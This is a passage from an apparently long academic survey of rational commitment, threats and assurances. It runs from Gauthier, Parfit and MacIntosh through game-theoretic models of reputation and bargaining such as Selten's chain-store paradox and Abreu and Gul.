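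Gauthier himself rejects that principle. He imagines a demon who rewards people for various beliefs about rationality, and agrees that it could be rational to hold false ones. Parfit's demon rewards people for believing that acts are rational only if the agent's name is Bertie and he is wearing a pink bow tie. The principle also leads to contradictions, because one person may benefit from a belief about rationality and another from its opposite. If Gauthier claimed only that his theory is useful to believe, he would have to give up his main aim of showing that acting morally is rational, and treat the belief that it is rational as a helpful illusion.

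Kagan's objection defeats an argument for Gauthier's theory, but it doesn't show that the theory is false. One might still think the Self-interest Theory is seriously flawed because people do better by abandoning it. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, gives a short argument against this view. Any sane moral theory requires people to avert disasters. If a demon threatened to cause a disaster unless everyone abandoned that theory, the theory would require them to abandon it. Since some sane theory must be correct, a theory can be correct even if following it might mean giving it up.

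### Is it a handicap to be rational?

Gauthier's deeper complaint is that people can be worse off for being rational in the Self-interest Theory's sense. The straightforward maximizer always takes the best option available to him, and because he does, others offer him worse options. A theory of rational action is supposed to guide people towards what is good for them, so it seems odd that those who follow it perfectly should envy those who don't.

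Parfit thinks that this misdescribes the Self-interest Theory, which also tells people to acquire useful dispositions and differs from Gauthier's theory only about whether the resulting acts are rational. When such a disposition is worth having, nobody can follow the Self-interest Theory in every act, because someone who never acted against his interests would have failed to acquire the disposition. Parfit says that the person should then acquire it and accept the irrational acts that come with it, since that is the best he can do.

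Gauthier might answer, as he had about retaliation, that people can't easily become disposed to do what they believe to be irrational. The drug is a counterexample, but drugs and hypnosis have drawbacks, and it would be more convenient if people could simply decide to become so disposed. Parfit grants that believing Gauthier's theory might make that possible, but he asks how people would come to believe it, since knowing that a belief would be beneficial rarely produces the belief.

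Gauthier also argued that someone who accepts a policy cannot consistently reject the acts it requires, which Lewis had denied in the case of retaliation. Parfit adds that the policy does not require the acts. The robber leaves because the man is insane, and burning the manuscripts is an unwelcome side effect that does nothing to make him leave. If the man takes the drug knowing that he will burn them, he has accepted that this will happen, but he need not think it sensible. The same is true of A's digging, if all B needed was to see that she meant to dig.

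Parfit points out that good reasoning can be a curse too, since someone might reward people for thinking badly. Gauthier agrees, and says that no theory could avoid this. Parfit replies that a theory could easily avoid it by counting reasoning as rational whenever it is in the reasoner's interests. This would be absurd, and he thinks redefining rational action in the same way is no better.

The comparison does not quite settle the matter. Reasoning can be judged by a standard independent of its benefits, because it can go wrong by failing to track the truth. Gauthier assumes that the point of acting rationally is to do well, which makes it less absurd to judge a way of choosing by how well it serves the people who use it. But the coconut case is still a problem, because at the moment of the threat both ways of judging are available and only one of them keeps the man alive. Gauthier can prefer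 the other for its past benefits, but he can't say that it serves the man's interests now.

Gauthier's last defence was that "rationality" is a technical term, so it doesn't matter if some of his verdicts sound strange. Parfit rejects this because Gauthier also says that Schelling's Case shows that our ordinary ideas about rationality are mistaken. A theory that only gives the word a new meaning can't show that those ideas are mistaken.

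### Binmore's objection

The economist Ken Binmore attacked an earlier step. In *Playing Fair* (1994), he argued that Gauthier had changed the game. In the original game, A and B each choose between keeping the agreement and breaking it, and neither can respond to what the other does. Gauthier's people first choose a disposition, then look at each other, and then do what their dispositions dictate. For transparent people, the new game has these payoffs:

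| | B is a constrained maximizer | B is a straightforward maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| A is a constrained maximizer | 2/3 each | 1/3 each |
| A is a straightforward maximizer | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |

Here A can never lose by becoming a constrained maximizer, and she may gain. Binmore would accept the arithmetic, but he objects that this game gives the players two powers they lack in the original, to bind themselves in advance and to prove to others that they have done so. If people really have these powers, the game tree should show them as moves, like A handing her plough to the priest. If they don't, A will see that B is going to clear her ditch and will lie under the tree instead of doing her share.

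Binmore calls the mistake the Transparent Disposition Fallacy. In *Why do people cooperate?* (2006), he traces the idea that people can reliably signal their dispositions back to Darwin, who considered it at length and rejected it. Binmore adds that you only have to open a newspaper to read about successful deceit. The objection applies to threats as well as promises, because the A who burns the barn after a refusal has the same two powers, as does everyone on Parfit's island.

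The best answer is to admit that it is a different game and argue that it is the right one for some purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* article asks why anyone should expect a player to carry out a visible intention if he would gain by ignoring it. It finds such strategies more convincing in the work of Peter Danielson, who asks how to design agents that do well against many kinds of opponent. Danielson's agents are computer programs that can read one another. A program's strategy is part of the program, so it can't drop the strategy later. He wrote an approximate constrained maximizer that cooperates with copies of itself, which deals with Mintoff's worry that two of them might wait for each other.

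He also wrote a program for a disposition that Gauthier had left out of the comparison, which is to cooperate only with those who would otherwise defect. This disposition does as well as constrained maximization when it meets its own kind or an unconditional defector. It also exploits unconditional cooperators, getting 1 where a constrained maximizer gets 2/3. So constrained maximization may not be the best disposition to have, even when dispositions are fixed and visible.

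Parents are in something like Danielson's position, as is a state that writes its deterrent policy into law. They can choose a disposition for someone else or for their later selves, and they may be able to make it binding. In such cases the commitment is real, and whether others can detect it is a question of fact. But this answer to Binmore is of limited help to Gauthier, because a program that can't reconsider doesn't need a reason to do what it does. Gauthier wanted to show that A has a reason to keep working while she is still free to stop. She needs his argument less the more firmly her upbringing holds her to the work.

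## 1994 to 2013: Why an assurance may bind when a threat does not

Gauthier wanted to show that it is rational to keep one's word without also having to show that it is rational to carry out threats, such as a threat to burn a barn. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he distinguished the two by when the agent has to do something she would rather not do. Someone who offers help in return for help has to give it after she has got what she wanted, whereas someone who makes a threat has to carry it out only if she hasn't.

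Gauthier writes about assurances instead of promises because he wants to leave morality out of the discussion. An assurance is a sincere statement that the speaker will do something for another person if that person acts first, even though doing it will leave the speaker worse off.

### Two farming stories

Gauthier adapted the first story from Hume. Farmer A's crops will be ready next week and farmer B's in two weeks, and each would do better harvesting together than alone. B will help A only if he expects her to help him in return. But A is selling her farm after the harvest and retiring to Florida, and she doesn't care what happens to B. Once he has helped her, she has nothing to gain by helping him.

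If A always does what will be best for her from that point on, she knows she won't return B's help, so she can't sincerely say she will. She is a poor liar and B is a good judge of sincerity, so she harvests alone.

In the second story, A and B have farms on the same lane, and A's is nearer the public road. B looks after the far stretch, which only he uses, and the two have shared the upkeep of the rest. B now proposes to stop sharing, because A will have to keep the shared stretch usable anyway. A replies that if he stops, she will let it fall into disrepair.

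| | Outcome | For A | For B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | B helps, and A helps him in return | Second best | Best |
| | B helps, and A doesn't | Best | Worst |
| | B doesn't help | Worst | Second best |
| Lane | B goes on sharing the work | Best | Second best |
| | B stops, and A does it all | Second best | Best |
| | B stops, and A lets the lane go | Worst | Worst |

If A's assurance works, her own crops have been harvested and she still has B's to harvest, whereas a successful threat gets her her best outcome and leaves her nothing more to do.

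In the first story, A might also tell B that she won't help him unless he helps her. Gauthier counts this as a warning rather than a threat, even though B would lose by it, because A loses nothing by staying away from B's field if he has stayed away from hers. She would be making a threat if she said she wouldn't dig a profitable channel unless she got the largest share, because she would lose by refusing.

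### Which commitments to keep

A can't sincerely assure B that she will return his help unless she believes she will have good enough reason to do so. Gauthier imagines an objector, who he says in a footnote "might be Derek Parfit", who thinks that A's best reason is always what will be best for her from then on. The objector suggests that what matters most might change from the fact that returning B's help is part of the best plan open to her, while she is talking to him, to the fact that she would rather not return it, once he has helped. Gauthier answers that A can foresee this change, so she still can't be sincere. The objector then says instead that A should convince herself, falsely, that she will have reason to help.

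Gauthier thinks this last suggestion owes its appeal to a mistaken comparison with belief. The objector assumes that just as beliefs have to be true, acts have to be the best thing for the agent at the time. Gauthier sees no need for this standard. He judges a way of deliberating by all its effects on how well the agent's life goes, including the opportunities it opens up. If A deliberates in a way that lets her give assurances, she gets help with her harvest.

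But she shouldn't keep every assurance. Gauthier calls an act "intentionally compatible" with someone's earlier acts if she could have performed those earlier acts while intending the later one. Staying at home is compatible with having bought a ticket to Boston, because she could have bought the ticket while intending to stay at home. Breaking an assurance is not compatible with having given it sincerely.

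Gauthier first considers limiting people to acts compatible with everything they have done. But suppose A promises to meet a friend tomorrow, come what may, and has forgotten that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview. If the friend would hardly mind, it is surely rational to stay at home. He then considers requiring compatibility only with her earlier *rational* acts. This would excuse her from too many commitments. If she offered $100 for something she should have known the owner would sell for $50, she could take it and refuse to pay because her offer was a mistake, so nobody who knew this about her would sell her anything.

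His solution is to count carrying out an intention as rational only if A expects to be at least as well off as if she had never made the commitment. The buyer should pay her $100 if the thing is worth that much to her, because she is no worse off than if she had made no offer. The friend's meeting fails this test, so A should do whatever is best for her now. That might still mean keeping her word, for instance to protect her reputation.

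When B has helped with the harvest, returning his help gives A her second-best outcome. If she had offered no assurance, she would have harvested alone, which is her worst. Honouring the assurance therefore passes the test, even though she could do better by leaving for Florida. By the same test, the person in Kavka's toxin puzzle should drink, because a million dollars and a day's sickness is better than neither.

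Now suppose B has stopped working on the lane despite A's threat. If A carries out the threat, she gets her worst outcome. If she had made no threat, B would have stopped anyway and A would be maintaining the lane alone, which is her second-best outcome, so carrying out the threat fails the test. It also fails in the barn case, where A would have nothing after the fire but would have had 10 sacks if she had made no threat.

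When A makes an ordinary threat, she threatens to do something that she expects to be worse for her than putting up with the behaviour she wants to prevent. Carrying out the threat could leave her better off than if she had said nothing only if she had misjudged which would be worse, and she can't have expected that. If A deliberates as Gauthier recommends, she will therefore never carry out an ordinary threat, so she can't sincerely make one. Gauthier admitted that this was somewhat embarrassing, since it meant that his earlier defence of deterrence was wrong.

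### When an assurance carries a risk

Some assurances fail the test too. In another example in *Assure and Threaten*, B must decide whether to help A before either knows whether she will gain from the exchange. If he doesn't help, A gets 5 and B gets 9. If both help, B gets 10, while A gets 8 with a probability of 80 per cent and nothing otherwise. If B helps and A doesn't, she gets 10 and he gets nothing. Before A decides whether to help B, she finds out whether helping would leave her with 8 or nothing.

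If A assures B that she will help him whatever happens, he can count on 10, so he helps. She can then expect 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0, or 6.4, which is more than the 5 she would get on her own. But if she is unlucky, honouring the assurance leaves her with nothing, whereas she would have had 5 if she had never given it. By Gauthier's test, she should then break it. She knows this in advance, so she can't sincerely give the assurance.

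A could sincerely assure B that she will help if she is lucky. This would not persuade him, because he would then expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 from helping, and he can have 9 by staying at home. Only an unconditional assurance would persuade him, and A can't give one. A ends up with 5 and B with 9, instead of the 6.4 and 10 they could have expected.

An obvious repair is to let A refer back to her original decision, so that she should honour the assurance if it was reasonable to give it and she had allowed for bad luck. Gauthier held essentially this view in 1984, and it would also make it rational to carry out many failed threats. He wrote that a deterrer should stick to her policy because its expected value had depended on her willingness to do so. "So what?" Parfit asked, since this doesn't explain why she should remain faithful to the policy once it has failed.

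By 1994 Gauthier had his own objection to carrying out a failed threat. A makes a threat because she believes that doing so is her best course of action. When the threat fails, she learns that it wasn't, even if she had thought failure likely. If she burns the barn anyway, she is disregarding what she has just learned. Someone honouring an ordinary assurance has not learned that she chose badly, because she got B's help, which is what she wanted.

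### Policies and apocalyptic threats

Gauthier readmits some threats by considering policies. Suppose a firm has a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts its prices. Retaliating on a particular occasion may cost the firm more than it will gain, even allowing for its reputation. But the firm compares retaliating with never having had the policy, so retaliating passes the test if the policy benefits the firm overall.

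Suppose A has a policy of demanding six sacks from a different neighbour each year and burning their shared barn if the neighbour refuses. She gains six sacks when a neighbour agrees and loses 10 when one refuses. If two neighbours agree and the third refuses, she can burn the barn and still have two more sacks than she would have had without the policy. If the first neighbour refuses, burning the barn is rational only if she expects the policy to bring in at least 10 sacks later.

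In an unpublished manuscript, Mintoff objected that it can never be rational to start such a policy. As Finkelstein summarises the argument, nothing guarantees that the benefits will come, and a rational person would see this from the outset. She reports that Gauthier came to accept the objection. In this short form the objection seems too strong, because Gauthier's test requires only that A expect to come out ahead, which she might reasonably do if she has 20 years of threats before her. But if several neighbours refuse early on, A will no longer expect to recover her losses and will have no reason to burn the next barn.

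Gauthier thinks that even a policy can't justify what he calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would bring utter disaster on the person who carried it out. Such a threat may have a high expected value if it is very unlikely to fail. But if it did fail, she would lose more by carrying it out than the whole policy had gained or could be expected to gain. A rational person wouldn't carry it out, so she couldn't sincerely make the threat or adopt a policy that called for it.

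This limit may not always hold, because it depends on what would have happened without the policy. Suppose that without its commitment to retaliate, N's government would have suffered a nuclear attack 30 years ago, and that an attack comes now. Thirty years of peace followed by an attack and retaliation may be better than an attack 30 years ago. Retaliating could then pass Gauthier's test, although it would still add to the losses and achieve nothing. The same problem arises for the man with the coconut in the version where becoming a threat-ignorer once saved his life.

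Gauthier adds that it may be rational to have a threat policy only when dealing with people who are not fully rational. The rational response to a threatener may be a policy of resisting, so threats might never be rational in a world of fully rational people. He suggests that this may be what distinguishes threats from assurances, but doesn't pursue the idea.

The barn payoffs give it some support. If B has a policy of refusing threats and A can see this, he keeps 10 sacks in a year when he would otherwise have kept four. If she misreads him one year and burns the barn, he gets nothing instead of four. One peaceful year therefore makes up for one fire, whereas A needs two successful threats to make up for one failure. By Gauthier's test, resisting threats is easier to justify here than making them.

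But B's policy has a limit too. If A has a bomb and would use it, refusing her could leave him worse off than if he had never had the policy. By Gauthier's test, he should then give in, so he can't have a sincere policy of refusing whatever the consequences. Fully rational people wouldn't make such a threat, but he would be vulnerable to anyone irrational enough to make one.

### Is a lost chance worth paying for?

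Finkelstein argued in 1999 that the important difference is between plans with certain benefits and plans with risky ones. In her example, Clarence's field is twice as large as Doreen's, so she won't plough it in exchange for his help with hers, but she will give him a 50 per cent chance of her help if he commits to helping her either way. They both think this is fair. He loses the coin toss, so he has to plough her field and gets nothing in return.

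Clarence would be better off if he had never agreed, so by Gauthier's test he should stay at home. Finkelstein thinks that anyone who considers it rational to honour ordinary assurances should want him to plough. He bargained for an even chance of help, and he got that chance. Likewise, someone whose threat has failed still got what she sought, which was a better chance of getting her way.

This argument assumes that a chance of a benefit is a benefit in itself. Finkelstein points out that people given a lottery ticket may feel they have received something, even if it doesn't win. She also cites American court cases about risk. In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly*, the plaintiffs sought damages for injuries they traced to DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. The court made manufacturers pay according to the risk they had created, even if a company could prove that it had not caused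 a particular plaintiff's injury. Courts have also compensated patients for a lost chance of recovery.

Finkelstein's account still rules out many threats, because she counts the cost in full. By the time a threat has failed, the threatener is certain to bear the cost if she carries it out. Doing so is rational only if

increase in the chance of success × value of success > cost of carrying out the threat.

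On Gauthier's 1984 account, the cost of carrying out a threat was multiplied by the chance of having to carry it out. This matters in the case of Abigail, who wants to stop Burt from applying for a job that she hopes to get. She threatens to tell his wife that he is having an affair. The affair is with Abigail, so she also wants to keep it secret. Keeping Burt from applying is worth $1,000 to her, and telling his wife would cost her $300. The threat reduces the chance that he will apply from 80 to 60 per cent.

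The benefit of the threat is 20 per cent of $1,000, or $200. In advance, the expected cost of carrying it out is 60 per cent of $300, or $180, so it seems worth threatening Burt. But if he applies, Abigail has to weigh the full $300 against the $200. By Finkelstein's test she shouldn't tell his wife, and so she can't sincerely threaten to.

N's threat also fails. It reduces the chance of an attack by 15 percentage points, which is worth 15 to the government, but the government would lose 20 by retaliating. The barn threat fails even if B is certain to sign, because A can gain only six sacks and would lose 10 in the fire. If she first moved five of her sacks elsewhere, she would lose only five, and the threat would pass if B was more than 83 per cent likely to sign. In general, a threat can pass only if the threatener would lose less by carrying it out than she stood to gain.

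Finkelstein's test doesn't justify the assurance that troubled Gauthier, either. A gains 5 from B's help, but if she is unlucky, she loses 10 by returning it, a net loss of 5.

Clarence's lost chance is also doubtful as a reason to plough. A lottery ticket is valuable before the draw because it might win, but a losing ticket is worth nothing afterwards. Finkelstein recognises that her comparison could be used against Gauthier. If Clarence has no reason to plough after losing the toss, perhaps he would have had none after winning it, since Doreen would already have done her work.

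### MacIntosh's proposal to change one's aims

MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, argues that Gauthier can't justify keeping even a safe assurance. On both the 1984 and the 1994 theories, people go back to ordinary maximizing once the other party has acted, which MacIntosh calls the reversion problem. Suppose B has finished helping A with her harvest. A could now form a new intention to leave for Florida at once. Acting on it would leave her better off than never having formed it, so it seems to pass the 1994 test. B can foresee this, so he won't help her.

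Gauthier could answer that the new intention is incompatible with A's assurance, and that his rule limits her to compatible acts as long as the assurance passes the test. But MacIntosh can reply, as he did about retaliation, that once B has helped, A would do better to drop the rule as well. Gauthier once suggested in correspondence that a way of deliberating that lapsed like this would not be the most advantageous. MacIntosh agrees, but doubts that any way of deliberating can avoid the problem if A's aims stay the same.

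MacIntosh also questions why Gauthier treats threats so differently from assurances. A gives up an advantage when she honours an assurance, just as she would if she carried out a threat, but only in the first case is she still better off for having made the commitment. MacIntosh doubts that this difference justifies ruling threats out. If N's government can't threaten to retaliate, it avoids a small risk of a worse disaster but accepts a much larger risk of an attack. With the earlier figures, its average loss rises from 6 to 20.

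MacIntosh's solution, which he had already proposed for retaliation, is that people should sometimes change what they want. He holds that it is rational to do whatever best serves one's present desires, which may mean replacing them. Suppose the leader of N wants as few people as possible to die. If a commitment to retaliate is the best way to achieve this, she should come to want to retaliate in the unlikely event that the commitment fails. Her aims can otherwise stay as they were.

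After an attack, an agent who has changed her aims has no reason to revert to her old ones, because that would frustrate her new ones. She would not carry out her threat if she discovered that it could never have influenced the enemy. She might also change her aims again if that would serve the new ones better.

To make this more plausible, MacIntosh starts with a machine. The leader could rationally install a doomsday device, or wear an exoskeleton that would force her finger onto the button after an attack. The movement of her finger wouldn't have to be rational, because it wouldn't be voluntary. If she had no such machine, she could take a pill that made her want to retaliate. She would then press the button voluntarily, and it would be the right thing to do given her new desires. MacIntosh thinks a fully rational person wouldn't need the pill, because her desires would change by themselves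 when there was good reason for them to, much as her beliefs change in response to evidence.

He compares this with how children learn to be moral. Parents can often see what their children want, and may reward them only when the children really care about sharing. The children come to care about it because caring serves their original, selfish aims, and they still care about it as adults.

Many philosophers would call it bad faith to change one's aims for such a reason, but MacIntosh replies that a theory can't consistently forbid it. Suppose a theory requires people always to promote some aim and never to intend anything contrary to it. If taking the pill would best promote the aim by giving them a contrary intention, the theory both requires and forbids them to take it. He concludes that there is no aim that a rational person must always keep.

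Lewis could resist this conclusion, since he saw no inconsistency in approving of the intention to retaliate while condemning the act. These judgments would be inconsistent only if the wrongness of acting on the intention made it wrong to acquire the intention. MacIntosh assumes that it can't be rational to intend an irrational act, but Lewis and Gauthier disagreed precisely about whether it can be rational to make oneself irrational.

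### Has the threat become a warning?

If A has come to want to burn the barn after a refusal, she is giving a warning by Schelling's test. Whether she is giving one by Parfit's test again depends on what makes a person's life go better. MacIntosh measures this by the person's desires, so on his view she is giving a warning by Parfit's test too.

MacIntosh changes the problem. Gauthier wanted to know whether A could have reason to carry out a threat when doing so would work against her own aims. In MacIntosh's version, burning the barn serves A's aims by the time B refuses.

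Her situation still differs from the case in which the merchant wants the plot. She wants to burn the barn only because she committed herself to burning it to influence B, and she would not burn it if she had made no demand.

B can therefore protect himself by refusing anyone who acquired such a desire in order to influence him, as he would if A had left her plough with the priest. If A can see that he would refuse, changing her aims won't get her the six sacks, so by MacIntosh's own reasoning she should keep the aims she has.

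## 1978 to 2015: Economists model bargainers who may be committed

In MacIntosh's account, A profits from changing her aims only if B can see that she has changed them. Economists have mostly studied people who can't see one another's aims. In their models, B starts with a suspicion about what kind of person A is and revises it as he watches what she does. This gives A another reason to carry out a threat, because doing so may change what people believe about her.

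### The chain-store paradox

In "The Chain Store Paradox" (1978), Reinhard Selten showed that it is hard to justify the seemingly obvious idea that carrying out one threat makes the next more credible. In his example, a chain has a shop in each of 20 towns, and in each town a local trader is thinking of opening a rival shop. The traders decide one after another, and everyone sees what has happened so far. If a trader opens a shop, the chain's owner can either share the market with him or start a price war.

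| | Owner of the chain | Local trader |
|---|---|---|
| The trader stays out | 5 | 1 |
| The trader opens and the owner shares | 2 | 2 |
| The trader opens and the owner fights | 0 | 0 |

A price war is worse for both of them than sharing, so an owner who says she will fight is making a threat. She would fight in the first few towns if this kept traders out of the rest. But in the 20th town she has no later traders to deter, so she would share, and the trader opens. The 19th trader can work out that the 20th will open whatever happens, so the owner would gain nothing by fighting in the 19th town, and he opens too. The same reasoning applies to the 18th town and so on back to the first. All 20 traders open, the owner shares every time, and she ends up with 40.

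If she could convince the traders that she would fight in all but the last three towns, 17 of them would stay out and she would get 17 × 5 + 3 × 2, or 91. Even if 10 of the 17 tested her and she fought them all, she would still get 41. Selten admitted that he would follow this policy if he were running the chain. He added, in a passage quoted in *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox* (Kaneko and Ishikawa, 2023), that mathematically trained people seem to accept the backward argument but refuse to act on it. He thought this was because people make many decisions by routine, or by imagining how events might unfold, rather than by strict reasoning.

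Governments have sacrificed a lot for this kind of reputation. Myerson discusses the Athenian attack on the island of Melos, which Thucydides describes in his history of the Peloponnesian War. The Athenians sent a costly expedition to subdue Melos because they believed the islands they ruled would revolt if Athens spared it.

Myerson also shows that a threat can work even when both players know which round is last, if that round has more than one equilibrium. Suppose two people play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which either can gain 20 by being aggressive toward a friendly partner. They then play a second game in which each does best by matching the other. In that game they get 50 each if both are friendly and 20 each if both are aggressive. Each can threaten to be aggressive in the second game if the other is aggressive in the first. Once both expect aggression in the second game, each does best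 by being aggressive, so the threat is credible. It deters aggression in the first game because losing 30 later outweighs gaining 20 now. Selten's owner has no such threat, because sharing is always better for her in the last town.

### A small doubt about the owner

Two papers in the same 1982 issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory* offered another solution. In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) trace the paradox to common knowledge. The traders all know that the owner would rather share, all know that the others know it, and so on. Nothing she does can change this belief, so a trader who has watched her fight 19 price wars still expects her to share with him.

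Both papers therefore make the traders slightly unsure about the owner. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) suppose that she might enjoy price wars, in which case her threats would really be warnings. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, fighting certainly costs her more than sharing, but the traders suspect that she follows a simple rule of always fighting, which would make her a threat-fulfiller. The results are much the same, because the traders care only about whether she will fight.

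Selten's payoffs fit Kreps and Wilson's model once they are rescaled. A trader gets 1 by staying out and 2 by opening if the owner shares, so he opens only if he thinks the chance of a price war is below one half. Suppose the traders start out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that she always fights. Otherwise she is an ordinary owner, who is never self-denying. The last three towns then go like this:

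1. In the 18th town, an ordinary owner would fight one time in three. Together with the 10 per cent chance that she always fights, this makes the chance of a price war 40 per cent, so the trader opens. If she fights, the chance that she always fights rises to 10 / 40, or 25 per cent.
2. In the 19th town, after such a fight, an ordinary owner would again fight one time in three. The chance of a price war is now 50 per cent. The trader is indifferent, and stays out with a probability of two thirds. If he opens and she fights, the suspicion rises to 50 per cent.
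3. In the 20th town, an ordinary owner would share. If the suspicion has reached 50 per cent, the trader is indifferent and again stays out two times in three. If it is lower, he opens.

The ordinary owner has to be unpredictable in the 18th town. Traders would learn nothing from a price war there if she always fought, so the next one would open anyway. If she never fought, a single price war would convince everyone that she was a threat-fulfiller, and she would want to start one. At the equilibrium odds, fighting costs her 2 and gives her a two-thirds chance of getting 5 instead of 2 in the next town, so she is indifferent too.

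An ordinary owner with four towns left to protect would fight 78 per cent of the time, so the 17th trader faces an 80 per cent chance of a price war and stays out. With five or more left, she would always fight. The first 17 traders therefore all stay out, and the ordinary owner can expect 91, the same as if she had persuaded them that she would fight in all but the last three towns.

A trader opens only if the chance of a price war is at most one half, so any fight that follows at least doubles the suspicion. With n towns left, the trader stays out if the suspicion is above (1/2)<sup>n</sup>. When more than ten towns remain, a suspicion of one in a thousand is enough to keep the trader out. Milgrom and Roberts find that as the initial suspicion approaches zero, price wars become extremely rare, but the prospect of one still keeps traders out.

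The owner has to care about the future. An ordinary owner who valued each town less than 40 per cent as much as the one before would share as soon as anyone opened, and the traders would know this. Her reputation can also give her a reason to fight over very little. Myerson observes that a government may use force against a minor provocation to show that it would use force against a serious one.

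### How much must the traders know?

Kreps and Wilson report a remark by Paul Milgrom that shows Parfit's assumption of transparency is more demanding than it looks. Suppose every trader knows that the owner is ordinary, but none is sure that the other traders know. Each may stay out for fear that she will fight him to impress the others. She may even be willing to fight when she knows that they all know, so that later traders will think she is unaware of it. The reputation effect disappears only if everyone can see what she is like, everyone knows that everyone else can see it, and so on.

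Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, thinks the doubt is realistic in actual markets but that relying on it avoids Selten's original puzzle. In Trockel's version, the owner decides how she would respond before she learns whether the trader has opened. The trader can then expect her to fight without thinking her irrational, because planning to fight costs her nothing if he stays out. But in Selten's version she can change her plan after the trader opens. Trockel's version works only if something prevents this, which amounts to giving her a small power of commitment.

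The source of the initial suspicion also matters. It might exist because a few owners can bind themselves to fight. But if traders sometimes misread whether an owner has done so, an owner with this power may have little reason to use it. Traders who expect her to bind herself will dismiss any sign that she hasn't as a mistake. She can then stay unbound and still be feared, and traders who realise this have no reason to fear her. The suspicion has a firmer basis if some people simply are threat-fulfillers, whether or not it benefits them.

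### When both sides try to commit

Only the owner of the chain has a reputation to build, but in most bargaining both sides would like to seem committed. The channel would bring A and B 12 extra sacks, but only if they dig it together. Each could announce a demand to the whole village, hoping that it will then be too embarrassing to accept less.

In "A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining" (1982), the economist Vincent Crawford models two sides that try to commit themselves to demands at the same time. Each learns only afterwards how much backing down would harm it. If it would harm both sides badly and their demands add up to more than there is to divide, they reach an impasse, although both would have preferred almost any agreement.

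To simplify Crawford's model, suppose that each attempt has an even chance of succeeding, and that a farmer whose attempt fails can back down at no cost. A farmer who attempts to commit demands 10 of the 12 sacks. If only one succeeds, the other settles for two, and if neither does, they split the sacks evenly. On average they get:

| | B attempts to commit | B stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| A attempts to commit | 4.5 each | A 8, B 4 |
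| A stays flexible | A 4, B 8 | 6 each |

A gets more by attempting to commit whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore try, and a quarter of the time both succeed and nobody digs the channel. They average 4.5 sacks each, instead of the 6 they would have had if neither had tried. If the demand were only eight sacks, A would do better to stay flexible when B attempts to commit, because she would otherwise give up four sacks, rather than two, whenever both attempts succeeded.

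In "Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining" (2008), Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen added a small cost of attempting to commit and let the two sides choose their demands. A wouldn't pay that cost to commit to six sacks or fewer, because she can do at least as well by staying flexible. The same goes for B, so anyone who commits demands more than half, and two such demands always clash. The size of A's demand therefore matters only when B turns out to be flexible, and then she wants it to be as large as possible. So each side either stays flexible or demands all 12 sacks.

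Without the cost, they might have settled on compatible demands, such as seven sacks for A and five for B. But B would get the same five sacks by staying flexible, so the cost leads him not to commit, and A then has a reason to ask for more.

The outcome depends on how reliable attempts to commit are. Suppose a bargainer gives up 0.3 sacks to make an attempt. If attempts always succeed and B expects A to commit, B can't gain anything by committing too, so he stays flexible and A takes everything. The roles could equally be reversed. In another equilibrium, each commits 95 per cent of the time, and they fail to agree in about 90 per cent of cases.

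But suppose that attempts succeed only nine times in ten. B now has a reason to try even when he is sure that A will, because he would like to be committed if her attempt fails. Both try, and 81 per cent of the time both succeed and the channel is not dug. More generally, if each attempt succeeds with probability q and the cost of trying is small enough, the probability of conflict is q². A small chance of failure thus removes the outcomes in which one side gives way, and leaves only the one in which both try to commit and usually fail to agree.

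### Waiting for the other side to give in

Bargainers can also talk for months and watch how stubborn the other side is. Kreps and Wilson had considered a chain store owner and a rival who are equally unsure about each other. The rival may be someone who opens a competing store even when he is certain she will fight, so both have a reputation to protect. In every round, an ordinary owner and an ordinary rival each have a large chance of carrying on and a small chance of giving in, and the first to give in loses for good. Milgrom and Roberts think this two-sided model closely matches several aspects of the price wars that broke out when Procter & Gamble took its Folger's coffee into markets in the eastern United States where it competed with Maxwell House.

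Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, build a theory of bargaining on this idea. With some small probability, each side is an obstinate type, who always demands the same share, accepts anything at least as good and refuses everything else. An ordinary bargainer can pretend to be one. As soon as she offers a compromise, the other side knows that she was pretending and can simply wait for her to give in completely. In effect, she can therefore only hold out or accept the other side's demand. Abreu and Gul show that this holds whatever the rules about who makes offers when, as long as both sides can make them frequently.

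Suppose A and B are dividing 10 sacks that neither can touch until they agree, and each demands six. Both prefer sacks now to sacks later, at a discount rate of 10 per cent a year. Levin (2006), in lecture notes also called *Bargaining and Reputation*, gives a short derivation of how quickly each must give in. Consider B's choice. He can concede now and take four sacks. If he waits, he loses 10 per cent of four sacks a year, or 0.4. But A may concede in the meantime, and he would then get six sacks instead of four, a gain of two. If she concedes at a rate of λ a year, waiting is worth exactly what it costs him when

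λ × 2 = 0.1 × 4,

so λ is 0.2, or about a 1.7 per cent chance each month. If A conceded more slowly than this, an ordinary B would give up at once. If she conceded faster, he would hold out, and she would have no reason to keep conceding at that rate.

For other demands, let a<sub>A</sub> and a<sub>B</sub> be the shares that A and B demand and r<sub>B</sub> be B's discount rate. A then concedes at the rate

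λ<sub>A</sub> = r<sub>B</sub> × (1 − a<sub>A</sub>) / (a<sub>A</sub> + a<sub>B</sub> − 1).

With demands of 0.6 each, this is 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.2, or 0.2 again. A's rate depends on B's impatience because her rate has to leave him indifferent.

Suppose each thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the other is obstinate. Only ordinary people concede, so the longer A holds out, the more likely it is that she never will. The chance that she is obstinate rises to 14 per cent after five years and 37 per cent after ten. After 15 years B is certain that she is. An ordinary B would also have conceded by then, so A becomes certain about him at the same time. If B became certain first, he would concede immediately. A would foresee this and stop conceding shortly before, but B is only willing to wait while A might concede.

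Half of these disputes end within 21 months. In one pair in 400, both people are obstinate and never agree. An ordinary farmer can expect the equivalent of four sacks today, which is what he would get by conceding immediately. An even split at the start would have given each farmer five. They lose a fifth of the harvest through delay, even though 90 per cent of such disputes are between two ordinary people.

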